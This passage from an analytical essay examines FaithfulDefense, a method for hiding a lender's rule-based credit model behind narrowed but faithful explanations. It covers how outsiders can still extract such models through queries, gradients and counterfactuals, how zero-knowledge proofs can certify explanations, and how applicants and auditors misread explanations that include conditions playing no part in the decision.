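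The gain was less clear on the Kaggle loans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the method has a greater advantage on larger datasets, but three datasets are too few to establish this, and the German one is also small. Another possible reason is that the loan data has about half as many features as either of the others, so the lender has fewer conditions to choose from. The attacker also made 2,000 queries, more than four times the number of loans in the dataset, so the decisions alone may have been enough to copy the model well.

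When the attacker used perturbation, FaithfulDefense sometimes protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 queries, but slightly less well after that. Zhong and colleagues attribute LIME's performance to the errors in its explanations, since an attacker can use faithful explanations directly to predict denials. So a lender that cares only about secrecy may still have some reason to prefer explanations that are sometimes false. But false explanations don't always protect a model. *AUTOLYCUS* reports that adding noise to explanations was ineffective against its attack.

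Random forests gave results similar to the single tree's, while gradient-boosted trees made stronger copies. Zhong and colleagues reply that both kinds of model are black boxes, so a competitor could not use them to give faithful explanations of its own. That would matter to a competitor that has to explain its decisions, but it would not stop someone who only wants to predict which applicants the lender will deny.

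The experiments also assume that the attacker knows how common each value of each feature is but not which values tend to occur together. A rival lender would probably know much of this from its own customers, for example that young applicants tend to have few accounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists such outside knowledge among the factors that repeatedly affect how much an attacker can learn. A rival might therefore need fewer queries than the simulated attacker.

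Zhong and colleagues designed FaithfulDefense to slow down attackers who try to copy a model, and they don't claim that it can prevent copying. Given enough queries, an attacker can copy a model from its decisions alone, and explanations make this easier unless they are extremely specific.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the lender. The greedy version usually took less than 0.1 seconds per explanation. The exact version and its padded variant took longer but were still faster than LIME in most cases.

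### Why the false-positive rate was zero

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues used the explanations to predict decisions. They counted a false positive whenever a test case met all of an explanation's conditions but the model labeled it negative.

| Method | FICO | German credit | Kaggle loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule plus random conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FaithfulDefense, all three versions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
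| LIME | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |

The zeros follow from Definition 1, because every explanation in the first three rows contains a complete rule of the model. A nonzero result would have meant a programming error. Adding random conditions to the rule would also score zero, as would sending each applicant her exact record, so the test can't show that FaithfulDefense chooses better conditions than a random procedure, or that the added conditions help explain the decision.

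LIME's false-positive rates are shares of the cases that the model labels negative, not of the cases that an explanation covers. For the fictitious lender, "unemployed" would wrongly predict denial for 70 of the 650 approved applicants, a false-positive rate of 10.8%, but it would be wrong about 28% of the people it covers. LIME's rate of 19.78% on the FICO data therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of its explanations were false. On the Kaggle loans, LIME's rate of 3.33% can represent at most three of the 96 test cases.

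The comparison also uses LIME for something it was not designed to do. LIME estimates which features influenced a decision near one case, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they had to "coerce" it into the comparison because its output can look like a rule. The false positives show that it is unsafe to read a LIME explanation as a guarantee about everyone who meets the listed conditions, but they don't measure how accurately it describes a model's behaviour near a single applicant. The experiments leave out SHAP because its scores can't be read as a rule.

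### Why the method offers no advice

Many applicants would like to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call this recourse. Zhong and colleagues give three reasons for leaving it out of FaithfulDefense.

They argue that recourse is hard to provide well because it requires knowing which facts an applicant can change and how hard each change would be for her. A bank doesn't know how difficult it would be for her to find a better-paid job, so its advice might be impossible to follow. Loan decisions usually depend on an applicant's credit record and employment, which in their view she generally can't change.

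Their second reason is secrecy. If the lender tells an applicant that changing a feature would change the decision, she learns that the model uses that feature. They expect that a lender forced to reveal this would go back to a black box. FaithfulDefense conceals it by mixing the conditions that mattered with others that didn't. Giving false advice instead would defeat the purpose of giving any.

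They say the relevant laws give applicants a right to an explanation but not to recourse, and suggest that the practical difficulties may be the reason.

The argument from difficulty is weaker than the argument from secrecy. A lender doesn't have to find the easiest change or predict whether an applicant can make it. For example, the lender could tell the employed 19-year-old who satisfies only R1 that it would have approved him with an income of 5K, and he could decide for himself whether that was realistic. The claim that loan applicants can't change the relevant facts is also hard to reconcile with the paper's list of benefits, which includes helping people improve their situation.

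The secrecy argument rests on a real conflict between hiding the rule and giving applicants useful advice. Suppose this applicant also rents and has few accounts, and the lender gives him the explanation "income below 5K, few accounts and renter". If the lender adds that an income of 5K would have been enough, he can tell that his accounts and housing didn't prevent approval. He also learns the income threshold. Without the advice, he might spend the next year opening accounts and still be denied because of his income.

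## What can be learned about the model from many explained decisions?

An applicant can't tell from a single narrowed explanation which of its conditions decided the outcome, but an outsider who collects several explanations, or who can submit invented applications, often can.

### What follows from one explanation

A denial without an explanation covers only one case, since it shows only that the lender refuses people with exactly that applicant's record. We can infer the outcome for 200 past applicants from R1, but for only 20 from the narrowed explanation "income below 5K, few accounts and renter".

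We can also compare the three by counting the rules consistent with each. Suppose 21 of the lender's conditions are true of the applicant, and an outsider knows the lender uses a decision set. After a bare denial, any combination of those 21 conditions could be the rule.

| What the outsider receives | Past applicants settled | Possible rules behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 1 | 2^21 − 1, about 2.1 million |
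| "Income below 5K, few accounts and renter" | 20 | 2^3 − 1 = 7 |
| R1, known to be a full rule | 200 | 1 |

The narrowed explanation is much closer to a bare denial than to R1 by the first measure, but much closer to R1 by the second, because the true rule, including the exact threshold of 5K, is always somewhere in its text. The outsider would have to try different incomes to find that threshold from decisions alone.

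Padding can further narrow the set of possible rules. The greedy and padded versions of FaithfulDefense always add as many conditions as the lender allows. If the outsider knows that this limit is two, a three-condition explanation must come from a one-condition rule, which leaves three possible rules instead of seven.

Approvals help too, even though they come without explanations. If the lender approves a renter with few accounts, no rule can consist only of one or both of those conditions, so the rule behind the explanation must include the income condition. But approvals can't show that the other two conditions are unnecessary, so the outsider needs to see other denials to learn that.

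### Adding up the regions

The simplest way to use many explanations is to treat each as describing a region of inputs where the outcome is known. Simulated attackers in experiments by Zhong and colleagues did this by predicting denial for anyone who matched an explanation they had already collected. A faithful explanation never has to be withdrawn, so the set of inputs with known outcomes can only grow.

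The number of cases that the explanations settle may grow slowly, however. Suppose the lender sends "income below 5K and age at most 20" to the 19-year-old and "income below 5K, few accounts and renter" to a 45-year-old man. The first explanation covers 40 past applicants and the second covers 20. Of the 40 young people, 25 have few accounts and 30 rent, so both explanations cover at least 15 of them. The second explanation therefore adds at most five people, and the two together settle no more than 45 of R1's 200 cases.

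An outsider learns much more by comparing the two explanations. Only "income below 5K" appears in both, so if they rest on the same rule, that rule must be R1, and the outsider knows the outcome for all 200.

### Dropping the conditions that do not recur

This comparison is an old idea in machine learning theory. In 1984 Leslie Valiant described how to learn a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, from examples that satisfy it. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes any that an example fails. It never deletes a condition that belongs to the rule, because every example meets all of the rule's conditions. Once the examples are varied enough, it has deleted all the irrelevant conditions.

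An outsider can do the same with explanations and has a head start, because each explanation already leaves out most of what is true of its recipient. A rough calculation, which doesn't come from Zhong and colleagues, gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that t applicants receive explanations based on the same rule, and that the same 20 other conditions are true of all of them. For each applicant, the lender adds three of the 20 at random. A given condition appears in one explanation with probability 3/20 and in all t with probability (3/20)^t, so

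expected number of added conditions common to all t explanations = 20 × (3/20)^t

| Explanations compared | Expected number left | Chance that any is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 7% |

Under these assumptions, three explanations usually expose the rule.

The calculation assumes that the outsider knows which explanations share a rule. If the lender quotes R1 whenever it applies, R2 when R1 doesn't, and R3 only when neither does, two randomly chosen denials share a quoted rule only 42% of the time. Comparing explanations based on different rules can mislead the outsider. For example, an explanation based on R2, "unemployed, savings below 5K, few accounts and renter", has only "few accounts" and "renter" in common with the one sent to the 45-year-old. The outsider might wrongly conclude that these two conditions form a rule, though seeing one approved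 renter with few accounts would be enough to correct the mistake.

It also assumes that the lender draws its added conditions at random. FaithfulDefense chooses them deliberately, which makes the comparison slower because it repeats the conditions it favours. For example, "Age at most 20" is true of a fifth of the people R1 covers. If the lender names it whenever it is true, it recurs in a fifth of later explanations based on R1. If the lender drew three of each applicant's 20 other conditions at random, it would recur in only 3%.

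Repeating earlier explanations also slows learning about the model, because comparing an explanation with itself eliminates nothing. But narrow explanations are hard to reuse. "Income below 5K, few accounts and renter" fits only 20 of the 200 people R1 covers, so nine out of ten later applicants under R1 would need a different explanation. Anyone who satisfies R1 but doesn't fit the earlier explanation must fail at least one of its added conditions, and the lender can't include that condition in the new explanation. The first new explanation based on the same rule therefore always eliminates at least one added condition.

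The lender could instead add common conditions such as "renter", which would survive more comparisons than "age at most 20" but would conceal the outcome for fewer people.

### Testing one condition at a time

An outsider who can submit applications can choose which cases to test instead of waiting for other people's explanations. Dana Angluin studied this kind of learning in her 1988 work on queries. In a membership query, the learner submits a case and receives its label, much as a loan applicant does. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and either learns that it is correct or receives a case it gets wrong. With both kinds of query, a learner can efficiently recover a decision set exactly, provided that no rule requires a condition to be false.

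One step of this procedure works directly on a narrowed explanation. The outsider begins with an application that the lender approved, say from a homeowner with many accounts, an income of 10K, a job, ample savings and no missed payments. To test "income below 5K, few accounts and renter", he does the following:

1. He changes the application to meet all three conditions. He knows the lender would deny it, because the explanation is faithful.
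2. He restores the many accounts and submits the application. The lender denies it, so he drops "few accounts".
3. He restores home ownership as well. The lender denies it again, so he drops "renter".
4. Only the income condition is left. Restoring that would give back the original application, which the lender approved.

Two queries were enough to recover R1. In general, recovering a rule from an explanation takes at most one query for each stated condition. If the lender adds three conditions to every explanation, those based on R1 and R3 have four conditions each and those based on R2 have five. An outsider with one explanation from each rule would then need at most 13 queries to recover the entire model. With 100 rules of three conditions each, he would need at most 600.

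That is well below the 2,000 queries after which FaithfulDefense still gave some protection in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. Their simulated attackers also changed one feature at a time, but used the answers to train a general-purpose model. They didn't try to work out which stated conditions formed a rule, so the experiments don't show how well narrowing protects against an attacker who does.

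The elimination argument works reliably only if the starting application meets none of the conditions in the lender's rules. Otherwise a denial may depend partly on something in that application, and the outsider may drop a condition that mattered. He also has to get unusual combinations of facts past the lender's checks, which is easier with an automated service than with a bank that asks for payslips.

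A lender doesn't answer equivalence queries either, so the outsider can't be sure that he has found every rule. If a rule has ten conditions and each independently holds for half of random applications, only about one application in 1,000 will satisfy the rule. Full-rule explanations have the same limitation, because they cover only rules that someone has triggered.

### Gradients and counterfactuals

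Most research on extracting models from explanations concerns explanations other than rules quoted from the model. Of the 25 studies that *SoK* examines, 13 are about copying a model, and these use gradients, counterfactuals, or scores and maps of feature importance. Their results show that explanations can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

A gradient lists how much a model's score would change if each input rose slightly. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of such a model is its list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals the whole model.

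They prove a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and the gradient stays constant until a unit switches. The attacker searches along a line through the input space, repeatedly halving intervals to find each point where the gradient jumps. The change in the gradient at that point reveals the unit's weights, except for their sign, which a second step recovers. With h hidden units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h regardless of how many inputs the network has, while learning from outputs alone takes more queries as the number of inputs grows. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

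*SoK* reports that in experiments on handwritten digits, a copy of the model reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. An attack can still require many queries even with gradients. *SoK* also describes a later attack on an image classifier in which gradients cut the number of queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

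A counterfactual is a case similar to the applicant's that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with a higher income. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes an attack that trains a copy of the model on both the submitted cases and the counterfactuals returned for them. Each query gives the attacker one example from each side of the decision boundary, so the training data are balanced even if the model rarely gives one of the two answers.

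They tested this on census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. *SoK* reports that the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how common each feature value was but not which values occur together, as Zhong and colleagues also assume. Offering several different counterfactuals, which are meant to give applicants more options, helped the attacker further.

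### Exact copies of trees and linear models

More recent attacks recover some models exactly. In 2025 Khouna, Ferry and Vidal published one for decision trees and random forests. The attacker asks for the nearest case with a different decision inside a chosen box of feature values. If there is none, the whole box receives one decision. Otherwise the answer shows where to divide the box, and the attacker repeats the question for each part. *SoK* reports that in many settings this attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier one that did not use counterfactuals.

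The method needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a box of the caller's choosing. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CUTPURSE* that real explanation services rarely offer this. A lender that sends narrowed explanations doesn't offer it either, but each explanation describes a box in which every case gets the same decision, which is the kind of box the method tries to find.

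Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, calculate how many answers it takes to recover a linear classifier. If the nearest counterfactual is the one at the shortest straight-line distance, one is enough. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the route's direction gives the relative weights and its endpoint gives the boundary's position. If distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual may change just one feature and reveals less. With p features, p + 1 counterfactuals are then enough, or 24 for a model with 23 features, as in the FICO data.

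Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which lie some way beyond the boundary so that a small change doesn't reverse the decision again. Like narrowing, this makes the answer less exact. The attacker then uses 24 robust counterfactuals and 24 ordinary decisions instead of the original 24 queries, but still recovers the model exactly. These results assume that the attacker can submit any combination of numbers and always gets a true nearest point.

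An outsider can also infer new decisions from known ones that he did not choose. Suppose a linear lender denied one applicant with an income of 2K and savings of 6K, and another with an income of 6K and savings of 2K. It must also deny anyone halfway between them, with 4K of each. If it approved someone with 6K of each, it must deny a person with 2K of each, who lies further along the line from the approved case through the 4K case. An outsider can settle such questions by linear programming, which checks whether any weights that fit the known decisions would give a different answer.

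An outsider learns more from a bare denial if they know what type of model the lender uses. They don't need to know this to learn from a narrowed explanation, because the lender has already guaranteed the outcome for everyone in the region it covers.

### Which part of an explanation helps

An attack that uses explanations may succeed because of them, or because it chooses its queries well. *SoK* recommends comparing it with the same attack without the explanations, keeping the number of queries and the attacker's other knowledge fixed. Many of the studies it reviews change several things at once.

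Magara and colleagues analyzed the components of *AUTOLYCUS*, the attack that inspired one of the strategies in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The attack uses LIME's ranking of features by importance to decide what to change in the next query. It also uses the cut points that LIME sets to divide each numerical feature into bins to choose values to try.

The tests of each part covered six datasets and five types of model, or 30 combinations. Choosing features by their ranking was no better on average than choosing them at random. SHAP rankings lowered agreement between the copy and the original by 0.16 percentage points, and LIME rankings lowered it by 0.64. The effect varied a great deal between models, and neither average was clearly different from zero.

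The cut points raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by as much as 41 points for one model. But LIME's default cut points are quartiles of the background data and don't depend on the model. Magara and colleagues had the attacker calculate quartiles from its own data instead. In the 12 combinations where the service's cut points had reliably helped, agreement was on average 0.7 points lower with them than with the attacker's own. It was 5.4 points higher with the service's cut points when the attacker had data from only a small share of the classes.

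They then built an attack that works without requesting explanations. It uses these home-made cut points, explores more widely and searches between cases with opposite labels. On datasets with continuous features, its copies agreed with the originals 7 percentage points more often than those of *AUTOLYCUS*, although it did slightly worse on purely categorical data. The attacker had more than the decisions to work from, since it also received probabilities and knew the type of model.

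The same distinction applies to a narrowed explanation. A rival lender with similar customers could estimate how many low-income applicants rent or have few accounts. It could not get the 5K threshold in R1 from its customer records, because that threshold is specific to the other lender's model. The lender takes its added conditions from the same list as its rules, so the rival can't tell them apart just by reading an explanation. But every explanation includes the part specific to the model, and the rival can identify it by comparing explanations or making a few queries.

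### Raising the cost of copying

Narrowing can increase the number of explanations or queries an outsider needs to reconstruct a model. Three applicants rejected under three different rules could no longer reconstruct the fictitious lender's model just by pooling their explanations. They would have to find other people the lender rejected under the same rules, or submit test applications. This extra work matters most if the lender can limit queries or investigate suspicious ones.

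However, limiting queries does not protect a model very well. *SoK* notes that an attack that needs few queries can look like ordinary use, and that an attacker can divide the queries among several identities. Rejected applicants who pool their explanations make no suspicious queries.

Narrowing the explanations cannot prevent copying, since Zhong and colleagues accept that a model can be copied from enough decisions alone. An attacker can also train a rough copy on those decisions and generate explanations from it, which *SoK* says is possible even if the service stops explaining its decisions. Concealing the rule only delays a determined copier, but it may permanently hide the rule from an applicant who receives one explanation and never compares it with anyone else's.

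### Proving that an explanation is correct

Someone who receives an explanation normally can't check that it came from the model that made the decision without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let her check this while the model stays secret.

In this system, the lender publishes a commitment before it accepts applications. The commitment is a short string calculated from the model's weights. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later pass off a different model as the committed one. With each decision, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed method of explanation correctly, using the committed model. The proof convinces the recipient of this without revealing the private data.

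Yadav and colleagues apply this to LIME, which tests the model on random cases near the applicant's. A dishonest lender could keep drawing random cases until it found a convenient explanation, so the system generates the cases from two secret numbers, one that the lender fixed in advance and one that the applicant supplies. The proof doesn't repeat all of LIME's calculations. LIME's final step fits a simple model to the results, and the proof only shows that this model is very close to the best possible fit.

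In tests on small neural networks with two layers of 16 units each, the lender needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the applicant's computer could check it in about 0.12 seconds.

The proof reveals nothing about the model's weights beyond what the decisions and explanations already reveal. It solves a different problem from narrowing, which reduces how much the explanations reveal. The proof also can't make LIME more accurate, so an explanation can pass the check and still be wrong about people who seem to fit it. Yadav and colleagues add that an owner could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and the proof would not expose this.

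The two approaches could work together. A lender could commit to its decision set and prove that the explanation contains a rule from that set, which is the test in Definition 1, without revealing which conditions belong to the rule. Yadav and colleagues cite a classical theorem that such proofs exist for any statement that someone who knows the secret can verify quickly, although they did not build such a system for rules. The applicant would then know that her explanation was faithful without trusting the lender. The proof would not stop an outsider from working out the rule by elimination, either by comparing explanations or by testing their conditions one by one.

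## What can applicants and auditors wrongly conclude from a faithful explanation?

The employed 19-year-old satisfies only R1. The lender writes to him, "We denied your application because your income is below 5K and you are at most 20." He will probably expect to get the loan once he turns 21. If he still earns 4K by then, the lender will refuse him again, because R1 does not depend on age. The explanation was faithful under Definition 1 and does not logically imply that he will get the loan at 21, but people ordinarily read such a sentence that way. An auditor checking the lender's letters for age discrimination can make a similar mistake.

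### Why the applicant expects age to matter

Logically, "if A, then C" leaves open what happens without A, but people often hear it as "only if A". The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky named this habit conditional perfection in 1971. When a neighbour says "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn", we normally assume that they won't pay us if we don't. The lender's letter similarly implies that if an applicant has an income below 5K and is at most 20, the lender denies them. People who hear this as "only if" also conclude that the lender accepts everyone else.

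The philosopher Paul Grice offered an explanation for inferences of this kind in 1975. He proposed that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by following certain maxims, such as being relevant and giving as much information as the situation requires. The 19-year-old can reach his conclusion from these two maxims:

1. The lender mentioned his age, so age must be relevant to the refusal.
2. "We refuse everyone with an income below 5K" is shorter and tells him more. A cooperative lender would have said that if it were true, so the lender must accept some people with low incomes. They can only be people over 20.

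Both steps are reasonable, but the conclusion is false. The lender accepted none of the 160 past applicants who had low incomes and were over 20.

Removing the word "because" and stating only whom the lender refuses doesn't solve the problem. The applicant would still wonder why the lender brought up age and reach the same conclusion by the same two steps.

Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, turn this sort of reasoning into a calculation. Their listener considers several possible states of the world and asks how likely the speaker would be to choose these words in each of them:

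belief after hearing the words ∝ belief before × chance that the speaker would choose them

Suppose an applicant thinks the lender's rule is equally likely to use income alone or income and age together. If the rule uses both, he expects the lender to name both. If it uses only income, he thinks there is a 5% chance that the lender would mention his age anyway. After reading a letter that names both, he should be 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%, sure that the rule uses age. But if he knew that the lender adds age to its explanations whenever it can, the letter would be equally likely under both rules, and he should stay at 50%.

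The reader of the lender's letter reasons correctly, but wrongly assumes that the lender writes like the speaker in Grusdt and colleagues' model. That speaker prefers statements that are true and informative. FaithfulDefense also produces only true statements, but it searches for the ones that cover the fewest people.

Grusdt and colleagues also stress background knowledge. In their example, an epidemiologist says that a conference will take place offline again if the pandemic is over next year. Our other beliefs about conferences determine how strongly we infer that it will otherwise stay online. Similarly, an applicant would be puzzled if the lender said it refused him because his income is below 5K and his surname begins with K. But he can easily believe that a lender cares about his age, his accounts or whether he rents. FaithfulDefense takes its added conditions from credit records,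 so most of them will be believable.

Psychologists study this inference as "denying the antecedent", which means concluding "not C" from "if A, then C" and "not A". *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes research that distinguishes conditionals expressing an obligation, such as "if Paul rides a motorbike, then he must wear a helmet", from those stating a fact. The researchers argue that people deny the antecedent with both types. This suggests that the lender can't prevent the mistake just by switching from one type to the other, but we can't tell from this how many recipients of a refusal letter would make it.

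### What the notice about other reasons corrects

Zhong and colleagues recommend a notice that there may be other reasons for the denial. This notice corrects one misreading but not another. The table shows two conclusions that the employed man and the unemployed woman might draw from "income below 5K and age at most 20", assuming everything else about them stays the same.

| Conclusion | Employed man (satisfies R1 only) | Unemployed woman (satisfies R1 and R2) |
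|---|---|---|
| "I would have got the loan with an income of 5K" | true | false |
| "I would have got the loan at 21" | false | false |

The notice is useful to the woman in the first row, since R2 would still have blocked her loan. Applicants can also overlook other rules when they get a full-rule explanation. If the lender tells them only "income below 5K", they may conclude that it accepts everyone who earns at least that much. That is wrong for 150 of the 800 past applicants with incomes of 5K or more, and the notice warns about these cases.

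The second row contains a different error. The conclusion is false for the man even though there were no other reasons to refuse him, because the age condition is idle, meaning that it made no difference to the decision. He can't learn this from a notice about reasons that the letter leaves out. At most, the notice makes him less confident that he will get the loan at 21, since there might be another reason to refuse him, but he will still think that his age counted against him.

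The notice can even help to hide the mistake. Suppose he applies again at 21 with the same income, and the lender refuses him, citing "income below 5K, few accounts and renter". He remembers that the first letter mentioned other possible reasons and assumes this is one of them, but R1 decided both applications. Without the notice, he might have asked why the explanation had changed.

A better notice would add that some of the listed facts may not have affected the decision. This would reveal little about the lender's model, because anyone trying to copy it probably suspects this already. But the applicant would know only that either his income or his age might be irrelevant. Zhong and colleagues say that applicants can use faithful explanations to "make improvements to their situation", but to do that he has to know which of the two to change.

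### How well readers notice what is missing

A warning works only if people can apply it, and readers often fail to recognise what an explanation leaves open. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) with 200 people in Britain, who read explanations of simple models that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. All the explanations were faithful to the models, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misreadings.

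Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the features, a counterfactual, and a ranking of features by importance. After each one, the participant judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

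Participants found it easier to judge what an explanation had told them than to recognise what it had left out. The map and the ranking were the easiest to understand but also the most misleading. Participants who misread an explanation tended to be overconfident, and those who recognised its limits were less confident.

One of the statements about the map resembles the lender's case. It was that body mass index and glucose, the map's two features, had influenced this person's result more than any others. Nobody could infer that from the map, because Xuan and colleagues had chosen them at random from the features with some importance in the model. A reader who accepts the statement assumes that a feature appears in an explanation because it matters, and the 19-year-old assumes the same about his age.

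None of the study's explanations contained an idle condition added to a rule, so it doesn't show how many applicants would misread the lender's letter. Researchers could use the same method to find out, by showing people the narrowed explanation and asking whether this applicant would have got the loan at 21, where the right answer would be "Cannot infer".

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that disclaimers are enough to prevent such misreadings. A disclaimer can't list everything an explanation leaves out, and it helps only people who understand it and can act on it. It also teaches them nothing more about the model and may reduce their trust.

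One proposal is to pair each explanation with a second one that answers the questions readers are likely to get wrong. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks, and an explanation ranks cholesterol as the biggest contributor to a patient's risk. The patient may think that lowering her cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual could show her that a smaller change in blood pressure, together with more exercise, would change it. She might then think those two factors matter most, but the ranking shows that cholesterol contributes more.

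The second explanation should share some content with the first, so that people can connect them, but it should mostly add something new. If H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first, then

information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

Xuan and colleagues think that pairing decision rules with counterfactuals adds little, because both describe which feature values determine the result. That seems right for a full rule, at least when it is the only one that applies. If the employed man already knows that the lender refused him because his income is below 5K, he learns little from hearing that 5K would have been enough. But if he received the narrowed explanation, he would learn from the counterfactual that his age was irrelevant. The counterfactual would also reveal R1, which is why FaithfulDefense doesn't offer it. The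 proposal is untested, since the researchers leave user studies to future work.

Readers may also judge an explanation's completeness by its form. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani asked participants to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of an unfamiliar event, such as a fictional machine called a Zindo narrowing an aperture. Some explanations were chains, in which A causes B and B causes C. Others gave two separate causes of C, or one cause with two separate effects. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

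| Form of explanation | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not tested |

Korman and Khemlani had predicted that chains would seem more complete because people can picture a chain as a single sequence of events but must keep two possibilities in mind when the causes are separate. They had not expected the low rating for a single cause.

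If this carries over to loans, applicants may judge a less complete explanation to be more complete. The complete reason for refusing the unemployed woman consists of two separate causes, R1 and R2, and the plain statement of R1 gives a single cause. A causal chain such as "you are young, so you earn little, so we refused you" might seem more complete than either, although the lender's model ignores age. However, the differences were only about half a point, and the participants knew only what they had read about the fictional events, whereas people know more about loans.

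### Does a more complete explanation help?

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the truth and completeness of explanations separately. They call an explanation sound to the extent that each part describes the system truthfully, and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system. Darwiche and Hirth use "complete" differently, since their "complete reason" covers all the reasons for one decision.

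Researchers built a program that recommended songs, and gave 17 people paper explanations of up to eight recommendations each. The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The most sound explanations described these trees, the middle ones replaced them with a single simpler tree, and the least sound used a tree with only one feature. To vary completeness, the researchers changed how many kinds of information they provided and how many similar listeners they showed. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements about how the program worked.

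| Soundness | Completeness | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 4 | three of the four best scores |
| low | high | 4 | second-highest average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |
| medium | medium | 5 | mostly among the lowest scores |
| high | low | 4 | among the worst scores |

People in the two high-completeness groups mentioned 5.5 correct features on average, against 4.3 in the other groups, and made fewer errors about features (4.6 against 6.3). Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for understanding. The lender's narrowed explanation most resembles the last row of the table, because it is true of everyone it covers but describes little of the model.

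This is weak evidence about loans. With so few people, a group can do well by luck. If the explanations had made no difference, the chance that one of the four groups would take at least three of the top four places is about 12%. The researchers had also expected the medium group to do best, so the first group's success did not confirm a prediction. They describe the study as qualitative, and it is better at showing what kinds of mistakes people make than how common those mistakes are.

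One of those mistakes was to assume that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of a singer's voice. Every participant made this mistake at some point, even though all had received a full list of the program's inputs. Participants were also poor at telling soundness from completeness, and their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. If people imagine extra inputs when they have the full list, they are unlikely to suspect that a condition in an official letter played no part.

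### What a protected feature in a reason proves

An auditor usually has a different question from the applicant's. She wants to know whether the lender's model uses a protected feature, meaning one that should play no part in the decision, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth show how sufficient reasons, which contain no unnecessary facts, can answer this. They call a decision biased if changing only the person's protected features could reverse it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They then prove two results:

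- A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when some decision it makes has at least one sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

An admissions classifier illustrates the difference. It admits students who have good grades and also meet one of three conditions: passing the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected attributes.

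The classifier admits Bob, who has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The decision has two sufficient reasons. One is that he has good grades and is male, and the other is that he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. The classifier rejects Nancy, who has the same grades and exam result but is a woman from a town that isn't rich.

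Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her grades and exam result are a sufficient reason to admit her, and neither is a protected feature, so the decision is unbiased. But her grades and hometown are also a sufficient reason, and hometown is a protected feature, which proves that the classifier is biased. If two women had good grades but failed the exam, and only one came from a rich hometown, the classifier would treat them differently.

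The second result depends on the sufficient reason being minimal. Suppose the reason contains a protected feature, but changing protected features never alters the decision for anyone who meets the reason's other conditions. Then we could remove the protected feature and keep the guarantee, so the reason would not be minimal, which contradicts our assumption. This argument doesn't apply to a narrowed explanation, which isn't minimal.

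Age is a protected feature in this example, and the fictitious lender has a rival with a stricter income rule. Both lenders refuse the employed 19-year-old, and both can send him the same letter.

| | Fictitious lender | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule | income below 5K | income below 5K and age at most 20 |
| Letter | "income below 5K and age at most 20" | "income below 5K and age at most 20" |
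| Type of explanation | narrowed | full-rule |
| Decision if he were 21 | deny | approve |
| Is the decision biased? | no | yes |

An auditor who assumes the letter gives a minimal reason would correctly accuse the rival but wrongly accuse the fictitious lender. If she knows that lenders narrow their explanations, she can't conclude much about either. Narrowing can also protect a biased lender, because when innocent lenders routinely mention age, a lender that really uses it can claim that the age condition wasn't needed to explain the decision.

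How much the auditor can learn from the letter depends on how the lender chooses its added conditions. If the fictitious lender names age whenever it is true, the letter is equally likely to come from either company, so it doesn't help her tell them apart. If the lender picks three conditions at random from 20, it names age in 15% of such letters. An auditor who began with even odds would then be about 87% sure that she was dealing with the rival. FaithfulDefense is more likely to leave her unable to tell the companies apart, because it selects for conditions that exclude many people, such as "age at most 20".

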